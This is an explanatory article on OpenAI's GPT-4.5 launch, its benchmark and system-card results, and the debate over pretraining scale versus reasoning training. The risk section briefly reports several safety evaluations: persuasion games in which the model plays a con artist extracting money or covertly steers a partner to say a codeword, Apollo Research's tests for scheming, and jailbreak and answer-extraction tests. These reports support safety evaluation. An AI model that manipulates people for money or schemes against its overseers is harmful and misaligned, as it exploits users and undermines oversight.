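# OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 and what it implied for pretraining scale

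## What did OpenAI say GPT-4.5 was when it launched the model?

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI called it a "research preview" and its "largest and best model for chat yet" in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). Its internal name was Orion. OpenAI did not publish the model's size. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that outside experts guessed it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

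People watched the release because GPT-4 dated from March 2023 and, late in 2024, several news reports had suggested that its successor was behind schedule and over budget. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) recounts how those reports started an argument in Silicon Valley about whether building ever larger models was still worthwhile. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected the idea that progress had stalled. Two former employees anonymously told Kahn that OpenAI had first meant Orion to be GPT-5, and that the model never showed the broad improvement that the name would have promised. OpenAI did not confirm their account. Still, the release let outsiders try a finished model that was much larger than the ones before it.

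### Training a model and serving it

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer gives the model a very large body of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the right tokens a little more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the document is already the answer, which is why OpenAI calls this process "unsupervised learning" in its GPT-4.5 documents. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues whatever text it receives.

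Researchers measure pretraining by test loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. A scaling law is a curve fitted to these measurements that predicts how far the loss will fall as computing power, data and model size grow. The curves flatten out because each further drop in loss takes a multiple of the computing power the last one did, so developers count their progress in orders of magnitude.

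Post-training covers all training after pretraining. OpenAI's (2025) system card for GPT-4.5, which reports the model's safety and capability tests, names two established methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer. OpenAI also used newer techniques that drew training data from smaller models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

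One form of post-training produces reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The developer uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, to teach a pretrained model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This takes extra computing power on every question, and much of a reasoning model's ability depends on it. GPT-4.5 did not have this training, and OpenAI said that it "doesn't think before it responds".

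Training ends before a model's release and produces a fixed set of parameters. Serving the model means running those parameters on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips also used for training) every time a user sends a message. A larger model generally needs more computation for each token it generates, so the total computation grows with both the model's size and its number of users. A company can therefore have a finished model but too few chips to offer it to all its customers.

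### The roadmap of 12 February

Altman announced GPT-4.5 two weeks before its release, in a post on X that Willison (2025) reproduced the same day. The post was mostly about products. ChatGPT users had to choose from a menu of models with confusing names, and Altman wrote that OpenAI hated "the model picker as much as you do". OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 next, "as our last non-chain-of-thought model". It then wanted to unify the GPT series, which answered directly, with the o-series of reasoning models by "creating systems" that could use all of the company's tools and "know when to think for a long time or not".

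GPT-5 was to be the first of these. Altman described it as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", the strongest reasoning model OpenAI had announced. The company would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". When asked for dates, Altman replied "weeks / months". Nolan reported that free ChatGPT users would get unlimited access to GPT-5 and that subscribers would get versions running at higher levels of intelligence.

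Gary Marcus, an emeritus cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of OpenAI, thought that Altman was presenting "a major retreat" as good news, Nolan reported. Marcus argued that scaling up data and computing power had failed to produce even GPT-5. His criticism has some merit if GPT-5 was supposed to be the next increase in pretraining scale, as the former employees' story implies, because Altman was now using the name for a combination of existing model lines. But a product name is weak evidence of how well a training method works, since OpenAI could use the name for any model it liked. The roadmap gave no figures on what the larger training run had gained.

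### Launch day and the GPU shortage

In a post on 27 February, quoted in TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Has "Run Out of GPUs"* (2025), Altman called GPT-4.5 the "first model that feels like talking to a thoughtful person" and said it offered "a different kind of intelligence". The "bad news", he wrote, was that it was "a giant, expensive model", and he cautioned that it "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI also wrote in the first version of the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the sentence within hours.

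The model's expense immediately limited who could use it. OpenAI had wanted to release it to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and Plus subscribers, who paid $20, on the same day, but only Pro users got it at launch. Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week, when it would open the model to Plus users, with hundreds of thousands more coming soon. On the launch page, OpenAI scheduled access for business customers on its Team plan that same week and for Enterprise and Edu customers the week after.

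The shortage behind "out of GPUs" seems to have been in the capacity to serve GPT-4.5 to users, not to train it. OpenAI had already finished the model, and it was in use by Pro subscribers and by developers on every paid tier of the API, the interface for building a model into other software. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's researchers said at the launch livestream that the model had been pretrained across several data centres at once. Altman attributed the shortage to growth in use, and Quartz quoted him as saying it was "hard to perfectly predict growth surges that lead to GPU shortages". The remedy was a week's delivery of chips, which could quickly widen access to a finished model but would do little for a company still in the middle of its largest training run.

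OpenAI ran short of GPUs again a month later, when Altman wrote that demand for ChatGPT's new image generator was "melting" them and the company temporarily limited its use (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). That shortage had nothing to do with pretraining scale. OpenAI was short of chips for its users generally, and a very large model made the shortage worse.

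Serving a model and training a new one do compete for hardware, however. OpenAI wrote on launch day that it had not decided whether to keep GPT-4.5 in the API for the long term, "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". It could not train a successor on chips that were busy running GPT-4.5. The shortage therefore shows that a larger model still needs chips after training, for as long as people use it, but it is not evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

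### Two axes of intelligence

OpenAI also wrote on the launch page that it advanced AI by scaling "two complementary paradigms", unsupervised learning and reasoning, which "represent two axes of intelligence". It said that unsupervised learning gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and better intuition, and described GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as successive steps along that axis. It said that reasoning lets a model work through hard problems in science, mathematics and logic, and described o1 and o3-mini as steps along that second axis. OpenAI made the same division in the system card.

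With this framing, OpenAI could explain in advance why GPT-4.5 would lose to the smaller, older o3-mini on mathematics, because it had scaled GPT-4.5 along the other axis. The explanation was convenient for a company launching an expensive product with uneven scores, but it was also a reasonable description of how the models differed. OpenAI went further when it called GPT-4.5 "innately smarter" than o1 and o3-mini, a comparison that no single test on the page could settle.

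OpenAI also described how the axes relate to each other, which matters more for the question of scale. It expected models like GPT-4.5, as pretraining made them more knowledgeable, to "serve as an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". On this view, reasoning training builds on a pretrained model, so a better base model should yield a better reasoning model. The claim was a forecast. OpenAI released no reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 alongside it, and the launch page contained no experiment comparing reasoning models trained from a smaller and a larger base. OpenAI was just as confident about scale itself, writing, "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities."

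OpenAI was less consistent about what it had scaled. The opening paragraph of the launch page called GPT-4.5 a step forward in scaling "pre-training and post-training". Further down, the page credited more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations". The appendix, introducing the benchmark results, attributed the gains over GPT-4o to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", which conflicts with the two earlier descriptions. If OpenAI changed the architecture and post-training as well as the scale, a comparison with GPT-4o cannot show how much of any improvement came from the larger pretraining run.

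### Was it the last model without a chain of thought?

GPT-4.5 was not literally OpenAI's last non-reasoning model. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching it, OpenAI announced and released GPT-4.1 in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-4.1*, calls the model the "smartest non-reasoning model" and notes that it works "without a reasoning step". *Reasoning best practices*, an OpenAI guide for developers, divides the company's models into reasoning models such as o3 and GPT models such as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also became available to paying ChatGPT users on 14 May, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

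OpenAI also dropped its promise about o3. On 4 April Altman posted a "change of plans", preserved in Willison (2025). OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, "after all", and GPT-5 would follow in a few months. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reported this as a reversal of the February plan. Altman gave three reasons, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*. GPT-5 could be much better than the company had first thought, joining everything smoothly had proved harder than expected, and OpenAI wanted enough capacity to meet demand. Both reasoning models came out on 16 April. That month the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in an overview, *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, that the GPT series and the o-series "remain separate for the time being".

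When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, one of its models still answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, and a router that picks between them for each question. OpenAI listed gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The card's list of models "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" includes gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions but not gpt-5-main. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, exactly nine months after Altman's roadmap, confirmed the difference by saying that the fast model, by then called GPT-5.1 Instant, could "for the first time" decide when to think before responding.

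The phrase is more accurate if Altman meant that GPT-4.5 would be the last flagship sold with no reasoning model attached. GPT-4.1 was a cheaper, specialised release, and GPT-5 came with gpt-5-thinking. Altman had also promised "systems", and a fast model and a reasoning model behind one router is a system. Fully merging the two took longer, and in August 2025 OpenAI still described a single model as a plan for the near future. OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers a year later, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), that "the same model now powers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning".

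Neither reading involves ending pretraining, though Fortune's launch report gave that impression. Kahn wrote that, according to Altman's announcement, GPT-4.5 was the last model OpenAI would build with the pretraining method behind ChatGPT, but Altman's post does not mention pretraining. "Non-chain-of-thought" describes what a model does when it receives a question, not the pretraining that gave it its knowledge. Kahn himself explains later in the article that reasoning models "start out with pretrained models". *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, another overview from DeepLearning.AI, stayed closer to the post and described a move away from developing general-knowledge and reasoning models separately.

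The confusion is understandable because, until late 2024, OpenAI's best-known advances had come from larger pretraining runs, and the resulting models answered without a chain of thought. The end of models without a chain of thought could therefore look like the end of larger pretraining runs. A narrower version of Kahn's reading is still possible, in which OpenAI would keep pretraining its models but stop relying on ever larger runs to improve them. Altman's phrase neither supports nor rules this out, because it isn't about the size of the next base model.

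## What did the system card and launch tests show?

OpenAI opened the chapter on severe risks in the first version of the system card with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do. In the same paragraph, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and wrote that it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". The company credited it with wider knowledge, better writing and a more refined personality, but no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its previously released reasoning models. It also wrote that on most of the chapter's tests, GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research, a web-browsing agent that runs on o3.

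Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line hours later, "for reasons unclear". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit institute Ai2, confirmed in a newsletter article, Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025), that the updated card did not contain it. Neither reported any change to the rest of the paragraph. OpenAI may have deleted the line because it clashed with the launch page, where the company called GPT-4.5 "a model at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the largest pretrained model need not be the most capable one. The launch page also repeated the claim about size and showed GPT-4.5 scoring lower than o3-mini on several tests, but it did not mention a tenfold gain in efficiency.

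### Efficiency and compute

The tenfold figure refers to computational efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of each calculation in a training run. A tenfold gain would let OpenAI reach GPT-4's level with a tenth of the calculations GPT-4 needed. The figure doesn't show GPT-4.5's training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, because a company could achieve that gain and then train its next model with the same compute as before or with ten times as much. OpenAI published neither GPT-4.5's training compute nor the measure of efficiency behind its claim. It probably did not mean that the finished model was cheaper to run, because it charged developers more per token for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4.

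Outsiders estimated GPT-4.5's training compute. Lambert put it at about ten times GPT-4's, assuming five times as many parameters and twice as much data (training compute grows roughly with the product of the two). He acknowledged that he had no released numbers to work from. According to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also assumed a tenfold increase and thought the improvements were limited for an increase of that size.

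OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute and also used it ten times as efficiently, or whether the company's figure loosely described the combined effect of more chips and better methods. GPT-4.5's training was equivalent to a hundred GPT-4 runs on the first reading and about ten on the second. The same test scores would be a much smaller gain for the increase in scale on the first reading.

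### Knowledge

OpenAI published the scores below in February 2025. The PersonQA scores are from the system card, and the rest are from the launch page. A dash marks a model that OpenAI left out of that comparison.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 37.1% | 61.8% | 44% | 80.3% |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 78% | 28% | 55% | – |
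| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 19% | 52% | 20% | – |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | – | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | – | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | – | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | – | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5's clearest gains were in factual knowledge. OpenAI's later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes SimpleQA as about four thousand short factual questions that its models answer without internet access, and defines a hallucination as an incorrect answer. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* gives the same SimpleQA figures for GPT-4.5 as OpenAI, but puts GPT-4o's hallucination rate two points lower.

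GPT-4.5's correct and incorrect answers on SimpleQA add up to 99.6% of the questions, so it left almost none unanswered. It made fewer errors than GPT-4o because it answered more questions correctly, while the share it declined to answer hardly changed. By the same calculation, o1 left about 9% of the questions unanswered.

PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. GPT-4.5 and o1 hallucinated at nearly the same rate, but GPT-4.5 seems to have attempted 97% of the questions and o1 only 75%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4.5 got about one in five wrong and o1 just over one in four.

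PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test, and Willison (2025) could find no further details about it. The scores for the comparison models also varied. In April 2025 OpenAI gave o1 an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* quoted the GPT-4.5 card as giving GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 30%, not 52%. GPT-4.5's own rate was 19% in both accounts, so the size of its lead is less certain than its score.

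Some independent evidence links these gains to size. On SimpleQA, the larger of the two gpt-oss models answered 16.8% of questions correctly and the smaller 6.7%, and OpenAI wrote in their model card that smaller models "have less world knowledge than larger frontier models". But a bigger model did not score highest on every test of knowledge. OpenAI had professional translators translate MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, into 14 languages. GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in all 14 and in English, by six points in Yoruba and less than one in English, but o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 in every language.

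### Reasoning and coding

GPQA is a set of difficult science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. On GPQA, GPT-4.5 scored about two thirds of the way from GPT-4o to o3-mini. On AIME it scored only about a third of the way, although that was roughly four times GPT-4o's score. These results matched Altman's warning that the model would not crush benchmarks.

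The scores fit OpenAI's account of two axes fairly well. The smaller o3-mini got 87.3% on AIME and 15% on SimpleQA, so a model can be very good at competition mathematics while knowing few facts. GPT-4.5, by contrast, scored higher on SimpleQA than on AIME. Pretraining may still help with mathematics, since GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o without learning to write out a chain of thought, but reasoning training helped far more.

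SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. The model receives the project and a description of the fault, but not the tests used to check its fix. GPT-4.5 scored about seven points higher than GPT-4o but 23 points lower than o3-mini.

The order was reversed on SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance jobs, where GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 of a possible $500,800 and o3-mini earned $89,625. GPT-4.5 made $144,500 of its total by choosing the best of several proposed solutions and only $41,625 by writing code. It chose correctly 44% of the time and solved 20% of the coding jobs, and deep research did better at both.

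### What human testers preferred

OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 57.0% of everyday queries and 63.2% of professional ones. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, so the everyday result is a modest advantage that a user might not notice in a few conversations. OpenAI did not give the number of testers or queries on the launch page.

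In Karpathy's informal polls, however, most people preferred GPT-4o's writing to GPT-4.5's, Lambert reported. Polls like these are weak evidence about the models' general quality, but they suggest that readers found it hard to detect the improvement in style that OpenAI had emphasised at the launch.

### Risk ratings and outside tests

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI rated models from low to critical and could release those rated medium or below. It rated GPT-4.5 medium overall. The scorecard on the *GPT-4.5 system card* web page lists the model as medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI had rated the smaller o3-mini medium for autonomy, so more pretraining did not automatically mean a higher risk rating.

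The individual tests support OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 trailed its reasoning systems. The gap was clearest with the deep research agent, which scored 38 points higher than GPT-4.5 on a set of practical computer tasks and 35 points higher on reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers. GPT-4.5 was closer to o1 and o3-mini. All three won at least a bronze medal in 11% of the machine-learning contests in MLE-bench, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 slightly outperformed o1 on SWE-Lancer. In simulated hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, GPT-4.5 solved 53% at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity, an area in which GPT-4.5 had rated low.

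METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had seven days to test a version of GPT-4.5 saved before OpenAI finished the model. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. In METR's quick experiments, GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1. These results may slightly understate its ability, because METR used agent software it had optimised for o1. METR also cautioned that testing a model only after training gives limited assurance of its safety.

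Persuasion was the exception to the claim that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities. In a game called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has supposedly just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model tested, but it often asked for only two or three dollars, so deep research collected more money in total. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner guessing the word, and GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. GPT-4o played the victim in both games, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.5 would persuade people. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to measure persuasion in the real world.

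Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of them), found that GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 but higher than GPT-4o.

Scale did little to improve GPT-4.5's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On StrongReject, which measures safety against the most effective 10% of known attacks, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for o1.

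### What the comparison with GPT-4o cannot isolate

GPT-4o was a natural comparison for GPT-4.5 because it also answered without a chain of thought, but OpenAI had changed more than scale between the two. In one test in the system card, the model plays a maths tutor who must not reveal an answer, while the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time, and GPT-4.5 did so 77% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, so much of that gain may come from post-training rather than the larger pretraining run.

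On the practical computer tasks, the released GPT-4.5 scored 40% and a version without OpenAI's safety measures scored 25%. Both versions presumably came from the same base model, so the 15-point difference must come from something other than pretraining scale.

A cleaner experiment would compare the base models directly, or give a smaller and a larger base model the same post-training. The system card includes no results for GPT-4.5's base model, neither benchmark scores nor the test loss that scaling laws predict.

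The compute gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is also unknown. OpenAI's tenfold figure refers to GPT-4, while most of the launch scores are comparisons with GPT-4o. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the gap under the post *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* (2025). One estimated that GPT-4o's training had taken about 10<sup>26</sup> operations and GPT-4.5's perhaps three times as many. In this reader's view, OpenAI had "overtrained" GPT-4o, giving a fairly small model far more text than is best for its training compute, so that it would be cheap to serve. Another reader thought the estimate for GPT-4o was much too high and attributed that model's advantage over GPT-4 to better post-training and other innovations. The 24-point gain on SimpleQA would mean more improvement per unit of added compute if GPT-4.5 used three times as much as GPT-4o than if it used ten times or more.

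Both models had the same knowledge cutoff, October 2023, so GPT-4.5's lead on factual questions probably does not come from newer documents. Their training data may still have differed, since OpenAI had scaled up data as well as compute.

Lambert thought OpenAI had likely distilled the latest GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, meaning it used the larger model's output to train the smaller one. He inferred this from common industry practice and had no direct evidence. If he was right, the launch comparison understates what the larger pretraining run achieved, because GPT-4o's scores already included part of the benefit.

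GPT-4.5 disappointed Lambert, but he did not conclude that scaling had failed. He had expected this round of scaling to have obvious effects and found no clear jump in the capabilities researchers were measuring, although he called the SimpleQA gains huge. He described the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as going from "okay to good", and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as going from "great to really great".

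He also disagreed with the sentence OpenAI had deleted. He thought GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, though an unexciting one. He called it "oddly, ahead of its time" because AI companies had scaled a little beyond what their serving hardware could support. He expected it to matter more once OpenAI combined it with other advances, and suggested that a future reasoning model might descend from one trained on GPT-4.5. He based this on the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on its R1 model and on later research, which found that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models.

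## What did the people who built GPT-4.5 say about further pretraining?

OpenAI's researchers had better evidence than the launch tests because they could measure the base model directly and compare it with their own forecasts. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described those forecasts in an interview hours before the release. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him whether OpenAI had found the "scaling wall". Chen called GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Kantrowitz then asked whether similar additions of compute and data still brought the same gains at this size or smaller ones. Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

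Chen said that OpenAI projects how a new model should perform from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was the point "at that next order of magnitude". OpenAI did not publish the projection, and the evidence Chen offered in public was about the finished product. He told Kantrowitz that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work, which rounds up the launch page's figures. According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, he also mentioned that the model could draw pictures with text characters, which earlier models usually failed to do.

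Chen rejected the idea that reasoning models had made pretraining obsolete. "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of," he said, and a model "can't go in blind and just learn reasoning from scratch". OpenAI had made the same argument about two axes on the launch page. Chen also played down reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the training run several times. He said the company had done the same with GPT-4 and the o-series, because researchers often pause a run to diagnose it and then intervene.

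### A hundredfold for each whole number

Kantrowitz also asked why the model wasn't called GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI can predict the gain from another order of magnitude of scale, and that this model matched "what 4.5 would be". In a video that OpenAI released in April 2025, the team explained that each whole GPT number stands for roughly 100 times the compute. Half a number stands for roughly 10 times, because two tenfold increases multiply to 100.

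The convention fits outside estimates of the earlier models' training compute fairly well. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated GPT-4's compute in two ways, from its reported size and data and from its reported hardware. Both gave about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly 70 times as many as for the largest GPT-3 model.

Chen counted "efficiency improvements" as well as compute in his order of magnitude. By that measure, a run with four times the compute, used two and a half times as efficiently, would be a tenfold step. His wording favours the more modest reading of the system card's tenfold figure, which is about ten GPT-4 runs rather than a hundred.

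OpenAI can also use this rule, under which a tenfold increase in scale raises the version number by 0.5, to answer the former employees who said the company had first meant the model to be GPT-5. But Chen and his colleagues explained the rule only after the model was named, so their account can't show what OpenAI had planned to call it two years earlier.

### What "the same returns" means

A scaling law makes Chen's claim precise. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted test loss to training compute with a formula of this form:

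L(C) = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

L is the test loss, C is the training compute and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent, about 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model with a starting loss of 1.00, because OpenAI has not published a curve of GPT-4.5's loss against compute.

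| Training compute | Test loss | Fall from the row above | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

Someone who complains of diminishing returns and someone who denies them may be describing the same curve. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, so a developer who gets that 11% can truthfully report "the same returns". But each cut needs ten times as much compute as the one before, and the loss falls by less than a tenth as much per added unit. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

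OpenAI released some actual loss figures much later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should use log-perplexity, another name for the loss, to compare their models and to set common safety standards. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct token.

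Loss fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a step of half a number in OpenAI's scheme. That is close to the 11% predicted by the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, although they measured loss on different text. OpenAI's chart also includes GPT-4.5, but it arranges the models by date. Raschka took the chart as evidence that pretraining had not reached a plateau, but he still wanted to see it plotted against training compute. Only that version could show whether GPT-4.5 matched the projection by Chen's team.

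tmychow attempted an outside check with benchmark scores. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the models were so close in time, tmychow assumed that they differed mainly in compute, fitted a trend to their scores and extended it to GPT-4.5. The model came out on the trend or slightly above it. This supports Chen, though it rests on an assumed tenfold increase over GPT-4 and compares finished models from two companies with different post-training.

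### McGrew's case for spending the compute elsewhere

Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor as head of research, had left OpenAI by the time GPT-4.5 came out. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quoted his thread on X, in which he wrote that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025" because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He wrote that researchers could still find easy improvements in reasoning, and that pretraining wasn't dead but "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

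The returns in the table are roughly log-linear, meaning each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. McGrew expected the returns from reasoning to become log-linear too once researchers had used up the easy improvements. A larger pretraining run could then be worth the money again.

In June 2025, McGrew said on the Sequoia Capital podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that diminishing returns in pretraining are "baked in" because intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute. He added that a large pretraining run occupies a company's whole data centre for months. Better algorithms help a little with the next run, but mostly the company has to wait years for a new data centre. Reasoning was advancing much faster. OpenAI had gone from o1-preview to o3 in about six months, and McGrew thought the most interesting difference was that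 o3 could use tools while it reasoned. The team already wanted this feature when it was training o1 but needed time to build it.

McGrew still saw plenty of work for pretraining in 2025. Researchers could redesign a model's architecture to cost less to run or to make better use of long documents, and each new architecture would have to be pretrained from scratch and then trained to reason. Although he argued against a bigger run that year, he said on the podcast that there was no wall.

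His evidence from o1 is suggestive but incomplete, because comparing two finished models doesn't show what more compute would have achieved in either kind of training. o1 also used extra compute on every question, and it too began as a pretrained model. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison alone. If one method needs ten times the hardware for its next step and another needs six months of engineering, a company with limited chips has good reason to choose the engineering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* later explained OpenAI's priorities similarly, saying that post-training "had better returns on the margin".

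Chen and McGrew disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because Chen was asked about the slope of the scaling curve while McGrew was discussing what to invest in next. tmychow added a reason to expect a return to pretraining. Reinforcement learning in many separate fields is expensive, and so is serving a model that writes a long chain of thought for every user, so a bigger base model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer could eventually be cheaper.

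### Two years of work on one model

In the April 2025 video, Altman interviewed researchers Alex Paino and Daniel Selsam and OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who all helped build GPT-4.5. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's automated notes on the conversation, the team began about two years earlier, when it knew a large new computing cluster was coming, and planned for roughly a year before the main run started. The team set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. There is no scale on which one model is ten times as smart as another, so the phrase probably refers to the tenfold increase in compute and efficiency.

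The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Before the full run, the team did several very large trial runs to find out which improvements would still help at a larger scale. The team started the full run with unresolved problems, because fixing everything first would have delayed the work too long. New hardware fails often at first, and the failures became rarer as the engineers learned to handle them. At one stage the team's tracker showed about two years left until completion. Repairs and changes during the run shortened that time considerably, and some of the changes helped more than the researchers had expected.

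One bug that took particular persistence to fix crashed the run only occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand training steps, and would have been easy to ignore. The engineers had several symptoms that looked unrelated, and they voted on the likely cause. The fewest votes went to the correct answer, a fault in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used library for building neural networks. OpenAI mostly ran its own specialised code and used PyTorch's for unusual cases, so it was hitting a path through the library that few other users reached. Fixing that fault resolved all the symptoms.

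According to the longer quotations in Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI spread the run over several and had to change how it kept track of the model's state. He thought the existing system was already near the limit of what his team could manage. For another tenfold increase in scale, he wanted hardware and networks that could recover from faults without engineers having to keep the whole run going. The group expected that something like a run on ten million GPUs would happen but doubted that all the chips would work in sync.

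These obstacles to further pretraining are problems of engineering and cost. They don't imply that a model would learn less from a larger run once the run worked.

### Compression and the secret test set

Altman asked Selsam why unsupervised learning works. Selsam answered "compression", which *Language Models and Multiverse* (2025) places at 38:38 in the video. He started from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning. An ideal learner would consider every universe that could have produced its observations, treat simpler universes as more likely, and revise those odds with each new observation. No computer can do this in full. One approximation is to look for the shortest program that reproduces everything observed so far. Selsam described pretraining as a search for such a program for the data humans have produced.

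Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, storing that token takes one bit, and at a probability of one eighth it takes three. Test loss therefore measures how much space the model needs per token. To compress varied documents well, a model has to find what they have in common. On the team's account, this is why pretraining raises ability across many subjects, while reasoning training tends to bring gains in narrower fields.

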